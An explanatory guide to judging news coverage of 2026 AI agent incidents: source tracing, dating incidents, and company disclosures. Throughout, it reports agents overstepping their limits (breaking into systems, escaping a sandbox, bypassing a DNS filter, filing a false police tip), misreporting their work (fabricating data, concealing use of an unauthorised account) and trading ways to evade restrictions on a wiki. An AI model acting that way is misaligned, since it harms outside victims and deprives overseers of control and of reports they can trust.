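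The email experiment is the closest match for news about AI agents, because an AP story on five websites is also one text in several places. A reader may know that all five copies describe the same hack and still feel that hacks are common. But the students were judging how many people held an opinion, not how many times something happened, and the increase of six percentage points was modest. An older experiment that Weaver and colleagues discuss found that three arguments from one fellow student persuaded students no more than a single argument did. That experiment was about exams at the students' own university, and Weaver and colleagues suspect that people who already know what a group thinks can discount the repetition. Few readers have comparable knowledge of how often AI agents misbehave.

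### Many articles that rely on one source

The second mistake is to count copies of a report as confirmation of it. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested for this mistake in five experiments with 240 American adults each. In the first, people read fake news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read only one article on each side.

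Afterwards, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve. Compared with the third group, four articles with four experts raised the average rating by 15 points, and four articles with one expert raised it by 13. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. People could pick out the experts they had read about from a list, so they hadn't just overlooked the names.

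Some of this may be sensible, since four journalists who all quote the same economist may have checked and found that she was the best one. The second experiment therefore replaced the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax policy, who lacked the expertise to check. The result was much the same. In the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether articles with separate sources were more believable than articles that shared one. Half said yes, but even they were not reliably better at telling the two apart when they read the articles. They rated the separate sources slightly higher, by about 6 points, and the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

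The fifth experiment had a different result. Its articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus. Four articles with four witnesses raised people's confidence by 23 points, but four articles with the same witness raised it by only 4. When judging whether something had happened, readers mostly understood that several reports from one witness were still one person's account.

Stories about rogue agents contain both kinds of claim. The claim that agents got into Hugging Face's servers is like the one about the bear, because Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own logs. Claims about why they did it, how dangerous it was and whether such cases are becoming more frequent are more like those about the Japanese economy, because somebody has to interpret evidence that readers can't see. If the results carry over, readers should be fairly good at noticing that forty articles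 about the break-in rest on the same disclosure, but worse at noticing when forty articles repeat OpenAI's July explanation of the motive, which investigators later corrected.

Saoirse Connor Desai's team at UNSW Sydney later repeated the experiment with a fictional tax policy and got the same result, according to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022). But the team's own paper, *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021), argues that people make the mistake when they can't tell whether the original sources are independent. Four economists may all have used the same government figures, so a careful reader has some reason not to count the four economists as separate pieces of evidence. On this view, readers can notice repetition but lack the information they would need to deal with it.

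People also differ in how much weight they give to independent sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, published in 2025, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social media posts. Almost everyone moved towards the majority view. Most were about equally persuaded whether the posts relied on the same sources or independent ones, but some found posts with independent sources more convincing.

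### Old news in the stock market

In September 2008, investors mistook an old news story for a new one. A Chicago Tribune article from December 2002 about the bankruptcy of United Airlines appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of the Sun Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. United had left bankruptcy in 2006. The page didn't show the article's original date, and Google's news software listed the article as current. The next morning, 8 September, an investment newsletter sent a summary to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals. United's shares fell from about $12 to about $3 within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. They recovered most of the loss that day and closed at just under $11.

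The article was accurate when the Tribune published it, but it became misleading after software gave it a new date. The newsletter then made it look as if a second source had reported the news. The Harvard feed made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale when it misdated the METR investigation.

In a 2011 paper, the economist Paul Tetlock looked for a milder version of this across the whole stock market. He called a news story stale if its wording closely resembled that of the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, so investors recognised much of the repetition. But part of the price movement on the day of a stale story tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that some investors overreacted. The reversals were larger in shares that individual investors traded heavily.

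Similar wording is only a rough sign that a story contains nothing new. An August article that repeated the July account of the Hugging Face hack and added one sentence about 700 agents would look stale by this measure, even though it contained the most important new fact of the month.

### Warnings and labels

Warning people that the news exaggerates some risks doesn't seem to help much on its own. The warning doesn't tell them which estimates to change, or by how much. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that vivid memories and media publicity distort estimates, and asked them to avoid the error. Their estimates were no better than those of people who weren't warned. In a second experiment, students saw earlier participants' wrong answers and tried to improve them. Students who were also told the likely causes of the errors came closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with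 52% for those who weren't.

Drawing attention to sources works slightly better. In their third experiment, Yousif and colleagues told people in bold type to pay attention to the sources and had them identify the sources before giving an opinion. In the main analysis, a shared source still persuaded people about as well as separate ones. When the researchers left out the most extreme answers, people discounted the shared source somewhat, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. More specific information also seems to help. UNSW reports that the illusion shrank when Connor Desai's team told people how the original sources had used evidence. For an article about a rogue agent, this would mean saying that the figure of 700 agents comes from investigators who read the transcripts, and that the other newspapers took it from them.

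Some publishers and platforms have tried labelling old articles. In 2019, The Guardian made the age of its older articles more prominent on the page and in the preview images for links shared on social media. In 2020, Facebook began showing a notice to people who were about to share a news article more than 90 days old, but still let them share it. Both labels give readers a specific fact, unlike the general warnings in Oregon. To find out whether the labels change what people believe, researchers would have to compare readers who see them with similar readers who don't, not just count how many people decide against sharing an article. A notice could also put people off an old article that is accurate and still useful.

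An age label would probably have helped with the United Airlines story, provided the software had the right date. It would do little about most retellings of the Hugging Face hack, because these are new articles about an old event. For example, the magazine feature that mentions Larkfield's invoices would carry no label on the day it came out.

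## Finding out when the incident happened

Dating the incident behind a news story takes four steps:

1. Find the earliest disclosure. Search for the most specific detail in the story, such as the name of a website the agent got into, together with the company's name. Keep going until no result is older.
2. Look in the disclosure for the date on which the agent acted. It may also give the dates on which someone found out, told the victim or published a report, and these are easy to mistake for the date of the incident.
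3. Fill in the five dates, as for Larkfield's invoices. Write a range if the source gives only a month, and leave a gap if it gives nothing.
4. Compare the date of action, the model and the victim with incidents that were already public.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reported on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic's agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The headline above the article began "Anthropic Discloses", in the present tense. The article gives the date of the disclosure, 9 October, but not the date of the tip. A reader who had missed the earlier coverage could easily think the tip was sent in mid-October.

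A search for the police department and Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, leads back to a group of stories from 9 and 10 October. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the police disclosed the incident first, in a press release on the morning of 9 October. Anthropic published its own report later that day. The victim's website is therefore worth checking as well as the company's.

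Most of the dates come from the police statement. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. An ABC story, republished as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, gives the time of the tip as 11:27 p.m.

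The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the tip form on a police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

| Date | What happened on it | In Philadelphia |
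|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The agent acted | Claude submits the tip |
| 28 September | Someone noticed | Anthropic discovers it |
| 9 October | Disclosure | The police issue a press release, and Anthropic publishes a report |
| 9 October | First press report | News outlets cover the story the same day |
| 19 October | The present article appeared | Cross retells it |

Articles tend to confuse different intervals. In the Philadelphia case, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, the police learned of it after 81, and the public learned of it after 83. Only the last of these is the disclosure lag. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, compares the 72 days with 84 days for an OpenAI agent's breach in Australia. But the 84 days ran until OpenAI told the Australian government. The comparable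 figure for Philadelphia is 81 days, so the two cases were almost equally slow.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police and another two to publish.

The last step is to check whether the tip was already public before 9 October. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September, but all four were break-ins during hacking tests, and none involved Haiku 4.5. The tip was therefore new to the public on 9 October. Cross's article retells it and adds survey results about companies' experience with agents, one set from 15 October. Cross also mentions other Anthropic incidents "from the same period", including unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's break-ins go back to April and, in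 one case, January, so the phrase doesn't help date them.

### Missing and conflicting dates

Many stories give the date only relative to when they were published. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, wrote for the AP that Anthropic had notified the police "on Wednesday". The story was published on Saturday 10 October, so Wednesday was 7 October. If another site reposts the same text a week later, a reader who counts back from the new date will get the wrong day.

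Time zones can also move a date by a day. When the tip arrived, it was 18 July in Philadelphia and 19 July in London. Cross's article came out on 19 October Australian time, which was 18 October in the United States. A one-day difference between two sources is therefore no reason to suspect two incidents.

A missing year causes more trouble. On the same Friday as the Philadelphia disclosure, the public learned that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The applications were incomplete, and the department didn't process them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports them without any date of action. Other outlets disagree about when it happened:

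| Source | Date given for 19 applications | Date given for the other one |
|---|---|---|
| PJ Media | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| TGCOM24 | August, no year | May, no year |
| Tribune Online | August 2026 | May |

PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) attributes its dates to a State Department official. TGCOM24's *Anthropic*, an Italian report, relies on The Washington Post. Tribune Online, a Nigerian news site, includes the applications in a November round-up without naming a source for the date.

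August 2025 is more likely. PJ Media is the only one of the three that both gives a year and names its source for it. TGCOM24 mentions August before May, which is the natural order if the August applications came first. Whoever compiled the round-up may have read "August" in an October story and assumed it meant the most recent one. The State Department's own statement could settle the question. The year matters because the applications stayed out of public view for more than 13 months if they date from August 2025, but only five to ten weeks if they date from August 2026.

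Some stories don't say when the incident happened. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* gives no date for another case from Anthropic's October report. Claude Mythos 5 was gathering data for a statistics task when it requested an access token from a state agency's website and got the data without paying the fee visitors were supposed to pay.

A reader can still work out the latest date the incidents could have happened. According to a White House statement that Ghaffary quotes, Anthropic discovered them in late September, and the activity had stopped, so the model must have acted by then, whatever the date on the article.

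The earliest possible date is harder to find. The model's name helps, because an agent can't act before its model exists. But an incident may predate the model's release, because companies test early versions first. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The type of test may also help. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so an incident in one of them can't have happened before then.

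For the state agency's website, the right entry is "by late September 2026", with no earliest date. The report came out in October, but that doesn't mean the incident happened then.

Outsiders sometimes cannot narrow a date further. Rep. Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside its authorised container. Casar wrote on 2 September that the company's reply did not address the question. Victims may not be able to check either. TechRadar's contributor points out that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the evidence can be gone before anyone tells them to look for it. The Philadelphia police were told nine days before a 90-day limit would have expired.

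### Break-ins that came out months later

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported this the same day. On 31 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) dated the break-ins to "earlier this year", which could mean any time from January to July.

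Anthropic's own post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), is more precise, but someone skimming it for a date could miss the sentence that puts the earliest incidents in April. The July dates in the post are for Anthropic's response. It started reviewing its test records on 23 July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.

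Anthropic did not date each incident separately or give the day in April when the earliest ones happened, so their disclosure lag can only be narrowed to between 91 and 120 days. Anthropic identified them only six days before disclosing them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

More posts about the same break-ins followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, opens by recounting them. The post is first-hand and newer than the July one, but it only retells these incidents. This is why the first step is to look for the oldest disclosure, not just one by the company.

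The September follow-up did contain a new incident. The incident in SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* was the fourth that Anthropic found, but it happened in January, before any of the others, and took more than seven months to become public.

Anthropic said that in July it wanted to publish quickly and used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of test runs. It missed the January case because the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, which later agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

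After that, the company looked for milder cases, such as forms that a model should not have submitted, and these made up the October disclosure. Anthropic's disclosures therefore followed the order of its search, from hacking tests to a wider set of records and from serious cases to minor ones. A reader who took the headlines as a timeline would think that Claude broke into three organisations in July and a fourth in September, then turned to government websites in October, getting into more and more places. But the break-in disclosed in September had happened in January, before the other three, and the Philadelphia tip had come before all of the disclosures.

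The word "latest" can mislead in the same way. Anderson called the Philadelphia tip the "latest example" of AI models acting in unintended ways, but it was only the latest to become public. An OpenAI agent had got past a restriction on 20 September, two months after the tip, and that incident was already public.

OpenAI's breach in Australia took place in June. According to Cross, an agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed both public and restricted data on health spending. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, rebuked the company, and it apologised. The news came out in September, but the breach happened before the Hugging Face hack. Cross gives only the month of the breach, but counting back TechRadar's figure of 84 days from 10 September gives an estimate of 18 June.

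Google's case is older still. Tribune Online reports that in May, a misconfigured sandbox let a Gemini model reach the open internet, where it got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. Google confirmed the incident about four months later, in September. A company can confirm something that others have already reported, so a reader who sees "confirmed" should look for an earlier account before recording September as the disclosure date.

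The fourth step also helps here. The Gemini case and Anthropic's July disclosure both involve three organisations, a misconfigured test and unwanted internet access. Someone who remembered only those details could mistake the September Gemini story for a retelling of the July one and miss three real breaches.

### OpenAI's September pause

An incident is harder to date when the news is about a company's response, because the response has its own date and can follow more than one incident. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models and in other work that let them use tools. News organisations gave different reasons for the pause.

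The AP linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Engadget said the sites included those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Press Trust of India relied on OpenAI's own report and gave a much more recent cause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run.

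OpenAI is better placed than a reporter to know why it paused, so 20 September is the better date for the trigger. The AP's account isn't necessarily wrong, though. The pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure about the government websites, and the company may have had both problems in mind even though its report names the most recent one as the trigger.

Fortunately, the reader doesn't have to know OpenAI's reasons to date the incidents:

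| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents probe US government websites | Summer | September |
| An agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI pauses training | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The pause does not belong in a count of incidents, because it was an action the company took. Readers who saw only the AP's version might conclude that OpenAI was reacting to old events and that nothing new had gone wrong. They would have missed an incident that was less than a week old and had been disclosed unusually quickly. Readers who saw only the other version would not have learned about the government websites.

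There had also been earlier pauses. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July disclosures, and had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. A story about an AI company halting its training in the late summer of 2026 could be about any of these pauses, and readers can't tell which from a round-up that gives neither the company nor the month.

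### How long incidents usually take to come out

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company with an interest in the subject, keeps a public list called the Agent Incident Ledger. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October the ledger contained 59 incidents in which agents had taken harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median disclosure lag was 70 days, and the longest was 329 days.

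With no other information, a reader can reasonably guess that the agent acted a couple of months before the disclosure. The margin of error is wide, since OpenAI disclosed its chatbot incident within five days, while Anthropic's January break-in went undisclosed for at least 213 days. If the story is a retelling, the time since the disclosure has to be added. The guess is only useful until the actual date is found.

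Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but accepted that companies may need time to fix a weakness before they describe it. Faster publication would have made little difference to the delay in Anthropic's July and October disclosures. The company published six days after identifying the first three break-ins and 11 days after finding the Philadelphia tip. Before that, it didn't know about them. OpenAI, by contrast, had apparently known about the German wiki for months.

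The disclosures also came in clusters. The ledger has 20 from September, about a third of the total, and there were batches on 16 September and 9 October. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. People who followed the news in October read about false tips and visa forms almost daily, but every incident that companies disclosed that month had happened in September or earlier, as far as the ledger records.

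Agents may still have caused incidents in October. Tribune Online's round-up lists a breach of several Indian companies' systems under that month, but names neither the agents' developer nor a source. Either the ledger omits this breach or the round-up gives the month it was reported. The ledger's dates may have other gaps too. If the visa applications date from August 2025, their lag was more than 400 days, well above the ledger's maximum, so Manifold must have left them out or dated them differently.

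The ledger's entries are also hard to check against other accounts because companies reveal so little. Manifold found that only 12% of the incidents came with the exact model and version, one of the details a reader needs to set an earliest date or recognise the same incident elsewhere. Fewer than a quarter came with a full explanation of the cause.

A larger collection, the Orca AI Incident Archive, opened on 24 September. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that it had 354 records, of which 51 were from September, more than from any other month, even though the data stopped on 22 September. The archive includes 70 records about policy and 85 about research, and only 25 of its records involve agents running out of control. Mynavi News describes the records as cases "confirmed" between December 2024 and September 2026, which suggests that the archive dates cases by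 when they came to light. If so, the September peak partly reflects when cases were made public rather than when they happened. Mynavi News also warns that further investigation may add records to past months.

The choice of date makes a visible difference even in a handful of well-known cases from 2026. This table counts each disclosure once, even if it covers three victims.

| Case | Agent acted | Became public |
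|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into another organisation's system | January | September |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | July |
| Gemini breaches three companies | May | September |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test | July | August |
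| Claude sends the Philadelphia tip | July | October |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | September | September |

Three of the eight cases happened in July, more than in any other month, and the other five were spread over the first half of the year and September. Counting by the month in which the cases became public makes September look like the worst month, because four became public then, though only one of those four happened that month.

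These eight cases got a lot of coverage, so they are not a fair sample of all failures. The totals by month of action are also incomplete. If the ledger's median delay is typical, about half of the incidents from late September would still have been unknown to the public at the start of December.

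## Tracing a story to its source and weighing company disclosures

On 15 October 2026, the Hungarian news site Infostart reported that OpenAI's runaway agents had meddled with Wikipedia too. Its article, *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), credits another Hungarian site, hvg.hu, which had relied on the technology site Bleeping Computer. Bleeping Computer had relied on the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and the only one of the four organizations that had seen the evidence.

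The foundation had searched its own systems and found that agents linked to OpenAI had edited articles without authorisation, had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool, and had sent millions of automated queries, which may have caused an outage in May. Its product and technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, said the edits were only tests and the public never saw them. Someone who read only the headline might think the agents had put false facts in Wikipedia articles.

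### Counting sources instead of articles

Most articles show where their information came from, with a phrase such as "according to" or "first reported by", or with a link on the word "report". Following these references back from article to article leads to someone who could observe the event directly or read the logs. The magazine stories about Larkfield's invoice loss all lead back to the company's own post.

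Two sources are independent if each could have known about the event without the other. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged this on X the next day. OpenAI counts as a second source even though Reuters prompted its statement, because it had its own records. A newspaper that rewrites the Reuters story is not a second source, because it relies on Reuters for its information.

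Rewrites can hide a story's source. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) is a Reuters story, with the agency's name at the end. *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, from the British radio station LBC, has almost the same text. Reuters wrote that OpenAI officials had kept the incident "under wraps", and cited its own earlier reporting. LBC cut the citation, so the claim appears with no source. Reuters also noted that OpenAI hadn't explained why it waited until after the Reuters story to discuss the incident. LBC wrote only that OpenAI hadn't explained why it waited. LBC credits Reuters elsewhere, but someone comparing the two articles could still mistake them for separate reporting. Searching for an unusual phrase in quotation marks, such as "impromptu message boards",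 finds copies like this quickly.

### Four versions of one announcement

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a system for disclosing "misalignment", the company's broad term for behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI published six reports alongside it on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" that it had observed in the previous six months.

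The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) covered the announcement in news-agency style. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* relied partly on Axios, and the Slashdot post mentioned in the first section relied on CNN. Each version is a typical step between a company's post and a social media feed, though they didn't copy one another in sequence.

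| Version | What it dropped | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | | |
| The Korea Times | Two of the six cases, and how often the behaviour occurred in each | The Hugging Face hack and the executives' calls for a slowdown |
| Gulf News | The same two cases | OpenAI's deadlines for publishing, and the wider dispute about regulation |
| Slashdot's headline | The differences between the cases | "Admits" and "Acting Deceptively" |

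The Korea Times and Gulf News both kept OpenAI's warning that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs, which is the most important sentence for anyone interested in frequency. But they dropped one of the more serious cases, in which a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as real data.

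News coverage also changed "unexpected or concerning" to "rogue". *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) both apply the word to all six cases. According to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI found all six during training or evaluation, which neither headline mentions.

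Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* turned the announcement into something like a rate, with "6 incidents in 6 months". This shouldn't be read as one event a month, because the first report alone covers 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions, and the second covers many copies of a model. The six months are also when OpenAI noticed the behaviour, which may have happened much earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one case to October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite it. This appears to be the case that Financial Express says OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026.

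### News built from press releases

Newspapers relied on text prepared by others long before AI companies began publishing disclosures. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin examined more than 2,000 stories from British national newspapers. They traced nearly a fifth of the stories wholly or mainly to public relations material and found that the papers relied even more on news agencies.

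IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) is a recent example of a news article that reuses a company's own text. Its list of cases includes the words "(opens in a new window)", a label from the links on OpenAI's page. It also contains the sentence "We identified 27 affected summaries", in which "we" means OpenAI, not the South African news site.

Pasted text can keep details that a rewrite drops. IT-Online's readers got the number 27 and the story of the invented earnings figures, which The Korea Times left out. IT-Online was less accurate when it used its own words, calling the six cases "vulnerabilities", a term for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, although most of them were things that models did. An obvious copy can be more useful than a fluent rewrite for tracing a story, provided nobody counts it as a second source.

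### What AI developers publish

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about how the model performed in tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes a web page that OpenAI set up to keep some of these results current after launch. A card can describe alarming behaviour that no one outside the company encountered, and a journalist may find it long after the tests.

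Developers also publish posts about single incidents, usually when an agent has affected someone outside the company. Examples include Anthropic's July post about the three break-ins and OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face hack.

OpenAI's misalignment reports are a third type, and they include cases with no outside victim. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The Korea Times reports that the Hugging Face hack would have been one of these, so the incidents that the public most needs to hear about can take the longest. The delay can be reasonable, since a company may need to warn the victims first, but the deadlines are little help in predicting when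 the next serious break-in will become public.

The programme also changes the number of stories. Financial Express reports that OpenAI used to wait until it had collected several cases, but now publishes them sooner, even if it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. If the company once put five cases in one paper and now writes five reports, journalists have five occasions to write about them, even though its models may be behaving exactly as before. By 21 November, OpenAI's page listed more than two dozen cases.

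The cases vary a lot in seriousness. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers a batch in October that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

Another report, Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, explains in its second paragraph that the agent was working on Sepolia, a network where programmers test software with tokens that have no monetary value. The agent needed some tokens to pay a fee, so it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses derived from publicly known recovery phrases, then spent tokens from one that had enough.

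The headline suggests a theft of real money, though the tokens were worthless. A reader who stopped there would miss the useful part, which is that the agent used an account it had no permission to use and then reported success to the user without mentioning it in its final message.

### Scripts that an agent wrote but never ran

On 18 November, OpenAI published a report about an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. According to *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent ran on an internal research model during a training run on 17 October, and its task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities.

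Partway through, the software replaced the record of the agent's work with a summary. This step, called compaction, is routine in long tasks because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. The summary correctly described the fitness document, but the agent started looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it began to write one that would add a hidden recipient to an email about costs. In its recorded reasoning, the agent called this recipient "attacker".

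The agent then retrieved the original task, which had nothing to do with email. In its reasoning, it attributed the mismatch to a quirk of the test environment and carried on. It finished by reporting that the summary email now copied in a personal mailbox, and it never delivered the document. OpenAI's automated monitoring found this case and eight similar ones in the same run. The scripts never ran, and no email was sent.

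OpenAI suspects the cause was training data meant to make models resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. OpenAI removed one such dataset, but models trained without it had behaved similarly, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Hindustan Times quotes the company as saying it is "uncertain".

At least five outlets covered the report within weeks, and all relied on OpenAI for the facts. Cornelißen lists a story by The Decoder from 19 November among his sources. An article on the German technology site t3n prompted Schock (2026) to write *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*. The link to the t3n article contains the German words for "loss of control" and "security incident". Schock, Cornelißen and Hindustan Times all state that the scripts never ran, but Hindustan Times introduces the case among "loss of control events"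 without mentioning that it happened in a training run.

Whether this was an incident depends on where the limit was. Copying someone's email to a stranger would clearly have crossed it, but the agent never got that far. Suppose Larkfield's agent had written a command to delete the 400 invoices but never run it. Larkfield would have lost nothing, but it would want to know about the command before giving the agent access to its payroll.

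The argument for publishing near misses is familiar from aviation, where a near collision can reveal the same fault as a collision. This report showed that an agent can go off course even after an accurate summary, whereas two of OpenAI's earlier reports had involved faulty summaries. The argument against publishing near misses is that they inflate any count that includes them and make the company with the best monitoring look like it has the worst agents.

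Both concerns are met if companies publish clearly labeled near misses and anyone counting incidents keeps them in a separate column. That column also needs a rule for reports that cover several cases, because OpenAI's single report covers nine. Only the email was a near miss. The user did experience an ordinary failure, asking for a document and getting a confident message about something else.

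### The wiki that OpenAI did not disclose

The German wiki incident became public after Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader who now researches AI, gave their findings to Reuters. They had been searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. On DseWiki, a site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents trading ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions.

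Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* retells the Reuters story, including the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the usernames, such as "OAIResearchMar26", seemed to refer to the company. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site afterwards.

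None of these clues is conclusive on its own, since anyone can choose a username and Azure has many customers. Together they made a good case. Antena 3's *Cum au evadat în roi agenții AI de la OpenAI*, a Romanian retelling, adds that Reuters also had two sources familiar with the incident. OpenAI's statement the next day settled who had run the agents.

Before publication, the company had told Reuters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen, because Reuters and the researchers had refused it access. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also disagreed with Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, who considered the agents' activity a hacking attempt.

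Retellings differ on how long OpenAI had known. Reuters wrote that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) also says it stayed secret "for weeks". Antena 3 reported that the company's leadership found out only the week before, while Techdirt's article suggested months. Unless Techdirt had information that Reuters lacked, "weeks" is the safer figure, because it comes from the agency that broke the story.

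The word "undetected" needs similar care. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the edits as undetected until late August. But a moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, and the agents had created backup pages in response, although nobody outside OpenAI had publicly worked out whose agents they were.

### Advertisement or admission?

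Some critics think such disclosures serve the companies, because a developer that says it can barely contain its model is also saying that the model is powerful. Molnar, the lawyer who spoke to The Indian Express, similarly argues that if only the companies that build a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks. She compares this with tobacco, pharmaceuticals and arms manufacturing. She also argues that catastrophic language moves regulation "into the future tense", so that lawmakers prepare for a later disaster instead of dealing with present harm.

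On the other view, disclosures harm the companies that make them. OpenAI's August report gave Senator Hawley material for his inquiry, and the Australian prime minister rebuked the company after he learned about the Medicare portal. Admissions can also put off customers, and lawyers can quote them.

The German wiki fits the second view better. If rogue agents were good publicity, OpenAI could have announced this swarm itself. Instead, it kept quiet for weeks while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face hack, and spoke only after Reuters had published. Its statement moved quickly from the incident to the industry's lack of a "clear standard" for reporting. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define one. OpenAI could have told the public about the wiki without a standard, though one may well be overdue.

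The framework came 11 days after the statement. It gives the critics some support, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and hopes that other companies will adopt similar standards. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on proposals for how companies should report incidents to the US government. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told NPR that the process was a step in the right direction but remained "internal and voluntary". Financial Express linked the reports to OpenAI's delayed stock market listing but offered no evidence that investors were the reason.

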